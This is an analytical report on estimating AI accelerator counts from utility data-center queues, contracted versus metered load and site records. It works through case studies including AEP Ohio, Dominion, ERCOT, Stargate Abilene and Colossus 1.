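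Construction data show that developers have planned far more data centers than they have started to build, but they don't show how many of the unbuilt projects were duplicates either. A May 2026 JP Morgan analysis cited by RMI found that construction had not started on more than 60% of the data-center capacity planned for 2027. In Minnesota, developers had proposed at least 11 campuses in or near Great River Energy's territory since 2020, and only Meta's was under construction by early 2025, according to Utility Dive.

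In 2025, transmission companies submitted a combined large-load forecast of 117 GW for 2030, which ERCOT reduced to 48 GW. The reduction reflects ERCOT's judgment about future demand and is not a count of speculative or duplicate requests. Part of it allows for completed sites that draw less power than they requested.

These figures cover different totals, so mixing them can lead to exaggeration. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, estimates that utilities' forecasts overstate national data-center growth by 25 GW in 2030. Those forecasts already exclude or discount most of the requests in the queues, so the queues themselves must be inflated by far more.

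### AEP Ohio as a natural experiment

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, is the clearest example of what happens when requests become expensive. It stopped signing up new data centers in March 2023 to study the effects of an expected 30,000 MW of new load, according to the law firm Vorys. It then proposed a special tariff for data centers. The state utility commission, PUCO, held hearings on the proposal in December 2024 and January 2025 (case number 24-508-EL-ATA) and approved a tariff later in 2025.

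Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Center Costs* confirms that the commission adopted a settlement between the utility, the consumer advocate, commission staff and others. According to St. John, the settlement requires data centers to commit for 12 years to pay for at least 85% of the energy they say they need, and to pay an exit fee if they back out. Applicants must also pay nonrefundable study fees, name a specific site, and own it or have exclusive rights to it.

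The pipeline reportedly fell to about 13 GW at first, and then further. In a letter to the commission on February 12, 2026, AEP Ohio put the signed agreements under the new tariff at 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Another 12.2 GW was already under contract before the tariff, for a total of nearly 18 GW. The original 30 GW of requests did not include those earlier contracts, so it should be compared with only the 5.6 GW signed under the tariff, a fall of 81%.

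This is good evidence that most of the original requests did not represent a developer who was ready to commit on these terms. It is much weaker evidence about duplicates, because a developer could have left for any of these reasons:

- It had applied in several states and chose another one.
- It never had a customer or financing.
- It had a real project but found the minimum payments too expensive.
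- It got tired of waiting during the moratorium, which lasted more than two years.

A utility would see the same withdrawal in each case, so the missing 24 GW could include many data centers that have been or will be built in other states, or almost none. To find out, researchers would need to get the names of the withdrawn projects and check whether their developers built elsewhere.

The starting figure is also disputed. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, argues that AEP never gave regulators concrete evidence of the 30,000 MW (The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026)). The association has an interest in doubting the figure, but AEP also had a reason to present a large one, since the expected load was its main argument for new rules. If 30,000 MW was too high, the tariff removed less than it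 appears to have.

The tariff reduced AEP Ohio's demand forecast much less than it reduced the utility's pipeline of requests. RMI reports that forecast demand for 2030 fell by about a third, which suggests that forecasters had already discounted many of the requests. At Indiana Michigan Power, which has the same parent company and adopted a similar tariff in 2025, the forecast fell by about half.

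### Deposits, minimum bills and disclosure

Fees and deposits make a queue position cost more than it is worth to a developer that probably won't use it. In the earlier example, raising the price from $100,000 to $2 million would make the application not worth filing. A minimum bill adds a much larger cost later. Under an 85% minimum, a developer that signs for 500 MW must pay for at least 425 MW even if it uses less, so it has a strong reason to avoid exaggerating a campus's size or signing for the same campus in two states.

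These measures discourage small speculators more than large technology companies. Wilson and Meyer doubt that financial requirements alone will remove the major uncertainties, because the companies behind many large projects are so rich. A company may still pay for both sites if a few months' delay would cost it more than a second deposit.

A Texas law passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to disclose whether they have requested power for alternative sites elsewhere in the state. This should help ERCOT identify duplicate requests made to two Texas utilities, but not a duplicate made in another state, such as Ohio. While the law was still a bill, Rábago told Utility Dive that it was not specific enough to have much effect.

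Texas has since weakened part of its detailed rules. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that in September the state's utility commission dropped a nonrefundable fee it had proposed in March and gave projects longer to meet their deadlines. Without the fee, keeping a speculative request in the queue costs less.

The Texas governor's audit may help identify duplicate requests. Projects must disclose their ownership and finances, among other things, or risk losing access to the grid (Patel (2026), *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler (2026), *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*), and ERCOT aimed to finish it by December (Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Ownership records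 could show that two companies with different names have the same parent. If ERCOT published the number of such matches, that number would be the first good measurement of duplicates in a large queue, though only for Texas.

RMI reports that Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act gives the state commission access to contracts between utilities and their customers. The act also promotes coordination with PJM and other states' regulators, to stop several territories from counting the same project.

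### Weighting requests by stage

Forecasters usually can't remove duplicates one by one, so they multiply each request by a probability that depends on how far the project has progressed. California sets separate probabilities for inquiries, active applications and signed agreements. For inquiries, it uses 0% in its low and middle forecasts and 10% in its high one. The probabilities for the other two stages are in the first section of this report.

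In a hypothetical region, utilities have 10 GW of requests: 5 GW of inquiries, 4 GW of applications and 1 GW of signed agreements. A regulator with access to every file finds that 3 GW of the inquiries and 1 GW of the applications repeat other requests. When a project appears at two stages, the regulator keeps only the more advanced entry. That leaves 6 GW of distinct projects.

| Stage | Requests | After removing overlap | Middle probability | Expected capacity |
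|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 5 GW | 2 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Application | 4 GW | 3 GW | 33% | 0.99 GW |
| Signed agreement | 1 GW | 1 GW | 70% | 0.70 GW |
| Total | 10 GW | 6 GW | | 1.69 GW |

The total is 0.5 GW with the low probabilities and 2.7 GW with the high ones. Most of the reduction comes from the weighting. Without removing duplicates, the middle estimate would be 2.02 GW, so eliminating 40% of the requests lowers it by only about a sixth. This is because most of the duplicates in this example are inquiries, which have zero weight in the middle estimate.

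Removing duplicate applications and then applying a historical success rate can discount for duplication twice. Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of building one data center and has applied for power at three equally likely sites. Each application has a 20% chance of success, and the three add up to the correct 60%. A success rate based on past applications would already account for duplicates, so a forecaster who removed two of the three applications and applied 20% to the last one would get a third of the correct value. After removing duplicates, the forecaster needs to use the 60% chance that the data center gets built at any of the sites.

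Past success rates also go out of date if developers start filing more requests per project. In the example, applying at six sites would cut the chance at each to 10%, even though the developer would be just as likely to build. ERCOT's queue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2024 and August 2026. If duplicates caused much of that growth, success rates from before 2025 would be too high for the new requests.

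The probabilities often have little evidence behind them. In EPRI's *Utility Experiences and Trends Regarding Data Centers* (2024), a survey of 25 utilities, one said it reduced all data-center requests by 20% based on experience, a much smaller correction than Atkinson's five to ten times. None of the utilities gave an explicit formula. Some utilities have more structured methods, such as Santee Cooper in South Carolina, which scores projects on site control, permits, financing and access to transmission, and also asks whether the customer is considering other sites.

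### The utilities' defense

Utilities argue that critics confuse the queue with the forecast, and the EPRI survey supports them on this point. Ten utilities had data-center requests equal to at least half of their current peak demand, but none of them expected data centers to exceed 35% of peak demand in five years.

Some utilities also say that their forecasts are based on firm commitments. PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania projects that data centers will more than triple its peak demand by 2030. Vincent Sorgi, the head of its parent company, told investors in November 2025 that the projects "are real" and that there was no near-term risk of building too many power plants. According to Levy, PPL said that contracts back the projects in its forecast, often with financial commitments of tens of millions of dollars. Such contracts are much better evidence than an inquiry, but the sums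 are small relative to the projects. A $30 million commitment is 0.1% of the cost of a 1 GW data center, at the $30 billion per gigawatt that the Maryland office cites.

Leaving out projects until they sign contracts can also produce a bad forecast. New transmission and other upgrades can take 5 to 10 years, while a developer may want power much sooner. Oncor says it has historically not signed a connection agreement until it could give the customer a start date, which may depend on regulators approving new lines. It therefore counts some projects without a contract if they have taken at least two steps, such as securing a site, paying study fees or attesting that the request is not a duplicate. Dominion Energy, which has more than 11 years of data on its data-center customers, found that weighting its contracted demand gave results that were too conservative, and switched to a statistical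 model of how those customers grow.

Utilities also generally have a legal obligation to serve customers who are ready to connect. Ruzycki told Utility Dive that in one sense it "doesn't matter" whether a project seems real, because the utility must find the power if the developer builds it.

These arguments are reasonable for grid planning, but they don't make the forecasts suitable for estimating compute. A planner may sensibly prefer a forecast that errs on the high side, because building too little can cause shortages, but estimating compute requires one that is right on average. Utilities also have a financial interest in high forecasts, since most earn a regulated return on what they build. A 2018 LBNL study of 12 western utilities found that most had overestimated demand growth in the mid-2000s, before the AI boom.

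### Future sites and installed chips

Even with every speculative and duplicate request removed, a queue is a forecast of future sites. Under the earlier assumptions, the 1.69 GW in the example could power about 960,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. But the region might have no accelerators today, since even a signed agreement can come long before any chips arrive.

The queue can also miss chips that are already running. A campus connected years ago may have replaced its old servers with accelerators without asking for more power, and a site powered entirely by its own gas turbines may never have applied for a connection.

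Queues are more useful for finding sites than for measuring compute. Georgia Power's public quarterly reports, for example, track announced loads and contractual commitments as projects advance. An analyst can use them to identify projects with signed contracts, then look for evidence of construction, a live connection and metered load.

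## Signed contracts and the load that actually appears

Data centers draw much less power than their signed contracts allow. In 2024, Dominion Energy's data-center customers in Virginia held contracts for about 8.1 GW, but their metered peak was about 3.6 GW. A chip estimate based on the contracts would be more than twice as high as one based on the metered peak. Either estimate could be wrong, because some of the unused power is for halls with no servers yet, and some is for servers running below their maximum.

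### Reading a docket

Contracted and metered megawatts rarely appear in the same document, so an analyst usually has to combine several. Besides the application, testimony and order, a docket often contains the utility's written answers to other parties' questions. Any of these may include a ramp schedule, which lists the megawatts a customer expects to need each year as a site fills up.

| Figure | Where to look | What utilities usually withhold |
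|---|---|---|
| Requested or contracted capacity | Applications for substations and power lines; transmission plans; service agreements | The customer's name and the price |
| Ramp schedule | Exhibits to a load forecast or resource plan; service agreements | Yearly figures for a single customer |
| Metered peak | Testimony about load forecasts; periodic reports | Readings for a single site |

*Final Order* (2025), a decision by Virginia's utility commission in case PUR-2024-00170, is a typical record of one site. It concerns a new substation called Centreport in Stafford County. Dominion told the commission that the two closest substations could not supply the total projected load of a new data center, whose owner appears in the order only as "the Customer". The projected load is what the customer expects to need, so it is closer to a contracted figure than to a metered one.

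Transmission plans cover many more sites. Dominion Energy's *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026) lists a reference number, county and total load for each request, again without naming the customer. One request, for a data center at the planned Alto substation, came before a planning meeting in December 2023, and Dominion presented its solution in October 2025. An analyst can use the reference number to follow the same site through later filings.

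Metered peaks are usually public only for groups of customers. Stan Blackwell, who directs Dominion's data-center practice, testified in 2025 that Virginia had 451 data centers using 3,583 MW in 2024, according to Virginia Business. That is an average of about 8 MW each, so most must be far smaller than a large AI campus.

Utilities may also keep their methods private. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel complained that outsiders did not know critical details of the thresholds PJM's member utilities used for including a data center in a forecast, even where the utilities' standards were fairly strict.

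Wilson and Meyer recommend that every large-load forecast state five things, which also make a good checklist for reading a docket:

- the share of projects that will enter service
- the date each one starts, including likely delays
- the peak load of a finished project, as a share of what the customer requested
- the ramp from the start date to that peak
- the load factor, which is average use as a proportion of capacity.

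A review of over two dozen forecasts found that utilities described them inconsistently. Some documents, including Dominion's, measure load factor against the customer's own metered peak, which gives a much higher percentage for the same site.

### Dominion Energy's three contracts

Dominion serves the world's largest data-center market and publishes unusually good figures on it. Its data-center customers sign three contracts in sequence, as Blackwell (2026) described in a January letter to PJM.

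The first is an engineering letter of authorization. The customer must control a site, submit an engineered plan and pay a $250,000 deposit. Dominion then spends 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could be available. The customer can withdraw afterwards, so Dominion does not count this capacity as firm.

The second is a construction letter of authorization. The customer has 90 days to request it and another 90 to sign it, or Dominion cancels the project. Once the customer signs, Dominion reserves capacity for the project. The customer must then repay Dominion's spending if it pulls out before the site has power, and must put down deposits for equipment with long delivery times. Dominion typically refunds the deposits about three years later, when it energizes the site.

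The third contract is the electric service agreement, which sets the contracted capacity, collateral and tariff. Dominion will not install a meter without one.

| Date | Engineering | Construction | Electric service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 26 GW | 5 GW | 9 GW | 40 GW |
| July 2025 | 30.1 GW | 7.1 GW | 9.8 GW | 47 GW |
| October 2026 | not given | not given | over 12 GW | 54.9 GW |

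The first row comes from Data Center Dynamics' *Dominion Energy nearly doubles data center capacity under contract to 40GW*, and the last comes from DiGangi's *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase* (2026). A Dominion spokesman told Data Center Frontier that the three stages do not overlap, so the total should not count a project twice within Dominion's territory.

Headlines tend to use the total of 54.9 GW, which would be enough for about 31 million H100s under the earlier assumptions. When Dominion last gave a breakdown, most of the total was for engineering studies and less than a quarter was under electric service agreements. Only capacity under electric service agreements can be powering chips.

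### What Dominion's customers draw

Blackwell (2025) reported in *Data Center Forecasting*, a September 2025 presentation, that metered demand from data centers grew from 462 MW in 2013 to 3,584 MW in 2024. Capacity under electric service agreements was 8,115 MW for 2024, so the customers' peak was 44% of the capacity they had contracted.

The 3,584 MW figure is billing demand, the sum of the peaks used to bill each customer. This sum slightly overstates how much the customers draw at the same moment. For 2025, Blackwell forecast a billing demand of about 4.15 GW, while the letter to PJM gives a coincident peak (the data centers' combined draw when the whole system peaks) of 4 GW. Choosing between these two measures changes a chip count by only a few percent, much less than choosing between capacity and demand.

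The ratio of actual load to contracted capacity does not seem to be rising. Blackwell's projection for 2026 was 4,753 MW, which would be 40% or less of the more than 12 GW under electric service agreements by October. Customers are contracting for new capacity faster than they are increasing their use of the capacity they already have.

Once running, Dominion's data centers draw power very steadily. Their load factor is approximately 90%, which in Dominion's usage means average draw divided by metered peak. The two ratios together give capacity utilization:

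Capacity utilization = (metered peak ÷ contracted capacity) × (average draw ÷ metered peak)

For 2024 this is 44% × 90%, or about 40%, so Dominion's customers use on average well under half the power they contracted for. An analyst who saw only the 90% might conclude that they use nearly all of it.

In a presentation to PJM, Dominion Energy (2023) advised other utilities to forecast metered load rather than the capacity the industry requests. Dominion fits statistical models to the meter data of its seven largest or fastest-growing customers, and to that of all the others as a group. It averages a high and a low scenario, then compares the result with its signed contracts.

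Dominion's signed contracts may support its forecast for fewer years than the company suggests. Blackwell argues in the letter that contracts for construction and service support the forecast through 2045. They total 16.9 GW, which forecast billing demand first exceeds in 2046. But this compares contracted capacity with forecast demand. If customers kept drawing 44% of their contracted capacity, their peak would be about 7.5 GW, which the forecast reaches in 2031. Customers may use a larger share as their sites mature. If they don't, Dominion will need many more contracts for demand to match the forecast.

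### How fast sites fill

Data center operators want the electrical infrastructure in place before they need it, so a new site starts well below its contracted capacity. Blackwell gives typical ramp-up times of three to five years for cloud companies, five to seven for colocation providers, and one for cryptocurrency miners, who often move into existing buildings.

If each kind of customer signs for 300 MW and fills its site at an even pace, then after two years a cloud company with a four-year ramp draws 150 MW and a landlord with a six-year ramp draws 100 MW. A cryptocurrency miner has already drawn the full 300 MW for a year, although its site has the fewest useful AI chips.

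These ramps may be getting shorter. According to Bisnow's *Dominion Energy Will Connect 15 New Data Centers In Virginia This Year*, Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, said customers who once took four to five years to reach their capacity could now take closer to two or three. An analyst who applies the old schedule to a new AI campus could therefore undercount its chips.

Slow ramps can explain much of Dominion's gap, but probably not all of it. If contracted capacity grows at a constant rate and each site fills evenly, then

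Share of capacity filled = (1 − e^(−*gT*)) ÷ (*gT*)

where *T* is the length of the ramp in years and *g* is the continuous growth rate. Capacity under Dominion's service agreements grew by roughly 20% a year from mid-2024, which makes *g* about 0.18. With five-year ramps, customers as a group would be using 66% of their capacity at any time, even if every site eventually used all of it. With seven-year ramps they would be using 57%. The actual figure of 44% is lower than either, so at least some customers probably never use everything they contract for.

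### ERCOT's adjustment

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, bases its load forecasts on figures from the utilities that own its power lines. A 2023 state law requires regulators to consider load that has no signed agreement yet when they decide whether a new line is necessary. ERCOT now lets utilities support such load with a letter from a company officer attesting that it will come. In the 2025 round, utilities submitted 132 contracted large loads for 2030 and 281 backed by officer letters. Their forecast of data-center growth by 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78 GW in one year.

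In *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) explained to ERCOT's board how ERCOT would use past experience to reduce these figures. Data centers due in service from 2022 to 2024 drew 49.8% of the load they had requested, so ERCOT would count new ones at that percentage. It would also assume that each new large load starts 180 days late, because the average delay was about 220 days. It would multiply loads backed only by an officer letter by a further 55.4%, the in-service rate given in the previous section.

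ERCOT applied the adjustments differently for its 2025 transmission plan, keeping contracted loads at their full size and dropping the delay (ERCOT, *2025 RTP Load Update*, 2025). The table shows what each forecast assumes for a data center that requested 100 MW.

| Forecast | With a signed contract | With an officer letter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' submission | 100 MW | 100 MW | None |
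| ERCOT's adjusted forecast | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW | 180 days |
| 2025 transmission plan | 100 MW | 27.6 MW | None |
| Energy forecast for setting ERCOT's fee | 49.8 MW | about 10 MW | 365 days |

The last row describes energy, and its 10 MW figure assumes that ERCOT multiplies the two percentages there as it does elsewhere. ERCOT wanted that forecast to be conservative because its revenue depends on it. The conservative forecast and the generous one serve different purposes, and an analyst who used either without reading its documentation could be wrong by a factor of two for contracted sites and ten for the others.

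The 49.8% figure is an imperfect guide to finished data centers. Many sites due in 2024 were probably still ramping up when ERCOT took its measurements, so that group's percentage should rise as the sites fill. The presentation does not specify whether "load" means a peak or an average, or whether the requested amount includes projects that never opened. ERCOT's delay and its 55.4% factor also partly overlap, since some of the missing projects were only late.

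No newer value appears to be public. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (May 2026) offered Texas regulators two ways to lower the forecast. The first was a new realization rate, based on computing loads that utilities had expected to energize by March 1, 2026, but the proposal gave no percentage for it. The second, which ERCOT preferred, was to use the forecast from "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large-load requests.

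The 2026 submissions needed some reduction. Utility Dive reported in April that the utilities' figures implied a peak of about 112 GW that summer, 14–24% above the 90.5 to 98 GW ERCOT expected. That forecast was only months ahead, and errors should be larger for later years. For 2032, the utilities' figures implied a peak of 368 GW, more than four times the current peak. By July, ERCOT expected demand only to double by 2032 (Cobler 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*).

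ERCOT's operating data give another rough estimate of the ratio. In June 2026, large customers' individual peaks for the month added up to 44% of the capacity approved to energize. The ratio for April was 65% when calculated from customers' all-time peaks, the measure that ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview June 2026* (2026) uses for its load queue. Both ratios include cryptocurrency mines and other large customers, so the match between 44% in Texas and 44% in Virginia is partly a coincidence.

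### Georgia Power's quarterly reports

Dominion and ERCOT provide ratios for large groups of customers. Georgia Power's quarterly large-load reports are more useful for following individual projects.

Comparing successive reports, together with commission staff's record of projects delayed, reduced or lost, shows how the load expected from a contract changes over time. Suppose a campus appears at 500 MW for 2027 in one report, at 500 MW for 2028 in the next, and at 300 MW for 2028 in a third. The first change delays the possible chips by a year. The second removes 200 MW of them, unless the developer found that the same servers needed less power than it had assumed. If the campus then disappears from the reports, Georgia loses the chips, though they may go to another state.

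Kahrl and Frick treat the same outcomes as financial risks to a utility's other customers. A large customer may take its full service later than planned, use less than expected, never take service, or close soon after starting. Early closure also matters for chip counts, because a contract can remain in force after the equipment has left the site.

### Which part of the gap means missing chips

Several things separate contracted from metered megawatts, and they have opposite implications for the number of chips.

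| Cause | What is at the site |
|---|---|
| Redundancy: spare capacity for failures and maintenance | No chips, now or later |
| Design margin: allowance for hot days and future equipment | No chips, unless the owner later uses the margin |
| Slow ramp and empty halls | No chips yet |
| Servers that draw less than their rated power | Chips that are working |
| Low server utilization | Chips that are idle or lightly loaded |

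Colocation adds to the first three. A landlord must be able to deliver all the capacity it has rented out, even if the tenant uses only half. Blackwell also notes that colocation companies compete for the same tenants, so several may secure power for business that only one of them will win. The others may be left with finished buildings that have power but no servers.

The size of the gap does not show which cause is responsible. Two hypothetical AI sites each contract for 100 MW and have a metered peak of 44 MW, the same ratio as Dominion's customers. Both keep 10 MW in reserve, which leaves 90 MW for equipment and its cooling.

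At the first site, 60% of the halls are full. The installed servers and their cooling could draw 54 MW but reach about 81% of that, similar to the percentage the H100 server reached in stress tests. Under the earlier assumptions, the site has about 31,000 H100s.

At the second site, every hall is full, but the servers mostly answer users' requests, and their power draw reaches only 49% of its maximum. The site has about 52,000 H100s, two-thirds more than the first, even though both sites have the same contracts and peak loads.

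Converting the contracted load would give 57,000 H100s for each site, and converting the metered peak at rated power would give 25,000. The metered figure is closer for the first site and the contract figure for the second. Evidence from outside the utility's files, such as photographs of how many buildings have working cooling equipment, could help tell the two sites apart.

Dominion's customers have a load factor of 90%, which rules out servers that are busy all day and idle all night. But it doesn't establish how heavily the servers are loaded or how full the buildings are. Servers that are lightly loaded around the clock would also draw power steadily, as would a building only half filled with servers, all of them busy.

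### LBNL's assumption of 50%

The same problem arises nationally when LBNL converts its Reference Case for 2030 into interconnection capacity, assuming 50% capacity utilization:

649,000,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 74 GW on average

74 GW ÷ 0.5 = 148 GW of interconnection capacity.

The second step depends entirely on the assumption. At 40%, the figure for Dominion's customers in 2024, the same electricity use would require 185 GW of capacity. At 60% it would require 123 GW, and at 80%, the top of Epoch AI's range for AI sites, 93 GW. LBNL's chip count would stay the same in each case because it does not depend on grid capacity.

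The evidence from Virginia and Texas makes 50% look reasonable for existing data centers, but it is less clear that the figure will hold for 2030. Rapid growth keeps utilization low because new sites are still filling, so utilization should rise if growth slows. Utilization at large AI campuses may also differ from that of the mostly conventional data centers in Dominion's records, particularly if one company plans the buildings, chips and power together.

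Tyler Norris, an energy researcher then at Duke University, also published an analysis of low utilization in July 2025. The subject is confusing partly because people in the industry often describe data centers as running at nearly full load. Dominion's figures show how that description and LBNL's can both be accurate, since its customers draw on average 90% of their own peak and 40% of their contracted capacity.

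### Confusing contracted and metered megawatts

Suppose an AI campus has a contract for 200 MW and a metered peak of 100 MW. A news report might call it a "200 MW" or a "100 MW" data center. The table shows how many H100s each figure could supply at rated power, under the earlier assumptions.

| What the analyst does | Power used | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the 200 MW contract as the metered peak | 200 MW | 115,000 |
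| Uses the metered peak correctly | 100 MW | 57,000 |
| Mistakes the metered peak for a contract and halves it | 50 MW | 29,000 |

The first error doubles the count and the second halves it, so two analysts who disagree only about what a number means could produce counts that differ by a factor of four. The count in the middle row is probably low, and the earlier correction for servers' actual draw would raise it to between 69,000 and 75,000.

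An analyst can easily discount the same request twice by accident. ERCOT's adjusted forecast already counts data centers at 49.8% of the power they requested, so applying LBNL's 50% to it would leave about a quarter of the request. LBNL's percentage is also a ratio of average draw to capacity. Multiplying contracted power by it gives average power, which fits the energy route, with its assumptions about busy and idle servers, but not a formula for peak power.

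If a contract is the only record, the most useful fact to find next is the date the site got power. A cloud company's 200 MW site that started five years ago has probably finished its ramp, and its owner may have already replaced the first servers. A site that started last winter could have anything from a single working hall to most of its chips, and a ratio from Virginia or Texas would do little to narrow that range.

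## Site records tested against known AI data centers

The same contract and meter reading can be consistent with several chip counts, so an analyst also needs evidence from outside the utility's files. Building a data center produces such evidence, including permits, tax agreements, and equipment large enough to appear in satellite images. At a few sites, companies have also disclosed how many chips they installed or how much power the chips need. Analysts can use those sites to test their conversion from megawatts to chip counts.

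### What permits and satellite images add

| Record | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for backup generators | The number and size of the generators, which often add up to the site's peak power | Some of the largest AI sites have much less backup than that |
| Air permit for gas turbines | Generation that the utility doesn't meter, and often blueprints and the owner's name | It describes planned equipment and may leave out temporary turbines |
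| Substation | A limit on grid power and a rough date for it | It may be ready long before the chips, or after them |
| Tax agreement | The developer's commitments to a local government | Plans change |
| Satellite images of cooling equipment | What was in place on a given day | The margin of error is wide, and some cooling is hidden |

Data centers need air permits because their diesel generators pollute. Many local governments post the permit documents online, but practice varies widely.

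Tax agreements often state a planned investment, which provides another rough way to estimate a site's power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to construction. A promised investment of $3.8 billion would suggest 100 MW of IT power if it includes the servers, but over 300 MW if it covers only construction.

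### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a guide to its IT power. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in a satellite image, counts the units and their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

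The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The images of one building at Google's Omaha data center show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and the model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. For other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's output with a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, and the output was between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy slightly, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference values, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment.

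For a new site, a more cautious figure is better. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value would have about an 80% chance of being between 71 and 140 MW, enough for 34,000 to 67,000 GB200 chips.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its model of evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. Epoch AI noticed the problem because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. The same mistake would be harder to catch on a whole campus, where such a total can be plausible. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 2,263 MW of IT power for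 the full Fairwater site in 2028.

### Stargate in Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene has eight buildings. Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI compared six values for the facility power of each building, some reported directly and others that it estimated from cooling equipment and chips. The values ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy.

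The campus uses air-cooled chillers, which need more power than evaporative cooling, so a peak PUE of 1.4 is a reasonable assumption. The table converts one building's power into a number of GB200 chips, at 2,090 W of IT power per chip.

| Facility power | IT power | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 139 MW (lowest source) | 99 MW | 48,000 |
| 147 MW (Epoch AI's choice) | 105 MW | 50,000 |
| 190 MW (highest source) | 136 MW | 65,000 |

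Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses a figure of 50,000 GB200s per building in its timeline. One of the timeline's sources is Crusoe's 2024 impact report, which gives figures for both power and GPUs. The middle estimate matches the timeline's figure almost exactly, and the highest is 30% too high. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the middle estimate would have been 59,000.

The match is partly circular. Epoch AI's chip model was among the methods behind its six values, and Epoch AI may have chosen 147 MW partly because it agreed with the 146 MW of facility power calculated from 50,000 chips. The comparison does support using rated power for a site's design capacity, since Crusoe's figure of 103 MW of IT power per building works out to 2,060 W per chip.

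Oracle has since confirmed the power but not the number of chips. In September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with a total of 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. According to an older press report cited by Lockwood, OpenAI and Oracle were to deploy 64,000 GB200s at Abilene by 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is about 100,000. The plan may have grown, or the second building may have taken longer to fill than Epoch AI assumed.

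Substation capacity would have been a poor guide to the number of chips operating while the campus was being built. At the end of 2025, the campus had a 200 MW substation, enough for about 68,000 GB200s. Two buildings were probably running by then, and the estimate would have been a third too low. By late July 2026, a second substation of 1 GW looked complete. Together the two could supply about 410,000 chips, twice the roughly 200,000 in the four buildings known to be operating. An estimate of 410,000 would have been nearly right for the finished campus, which should hold about 400,000.

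The campus also has gas turbines with a capacity of 360 MW, according to permit documents cited by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Lockwood describes the gas plant as backup power, but Epoch AI reports that the site currently runs on a mix of on-site gas and grid power. If the turbines only replace grid power when it fails, adding their capacity to the substations' would overstate how much power the site can use.

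It is also difficult to tell when a building starts operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in images from March 2026, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. The images did not show whether the servers inside were running. The *Changelog* shows that Epoch AI first dated the buildings' start to April 1, then moved the date to late May after Oracle posted on April 22 that 200 MW was operational.

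Forecasts of opening dates have been a few months too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Reaching 1 GW takes seven buildings, and Epoch AI now estimates November 1 for the seventh and eighth. It extrapolated that date by assuming that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had from a similar stage. Its latest total for the campus is 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The six buildings that Oracle has confirmed account for 618 MW and 764,000 H100-equivalents.

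### Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee

Colossus 1 is a better test of utility records because its power supply and chip count are both fairly well documented. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (acquired by SpaceX in February 2026), built it in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), delivers electricity bought from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. TVA's board must approve any industrial customer that uses more than 100 MW.

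The table shows how many H100s the grid connection could have run at each date, with a peak PUE of 1.4. The last column comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which draws on statements by Musk, xAI and the site's later customer, Anthropic.

| Date | Grid power available | H100s it could run | Accelerators at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 50 MW | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 50 MW | 25,000 | 200,000 |
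| May 2025 | 150 MW | 74,000 | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | 150 MW | 74,000 | 230,000 |
| May 2026 | 300 MW | 147,000 | over 220,000 |

In the summer of 2024, someone reading only utility records would have thought xAI's project was at an early stage. According to Enlit World, the site originally had access to 8 MW, and MLGW raised this to 50 MW over the summer. In August, MLGW's general counsel wrote to TVA's board about xAI's request for a further stage of supply at 150 MW (Sink, 2024). Sink confirmed that MLGW had studied the connection but said federal law made the results confidential. A month later, xAI had 100,000 H100s in place, four times as many as the grid connection could run.

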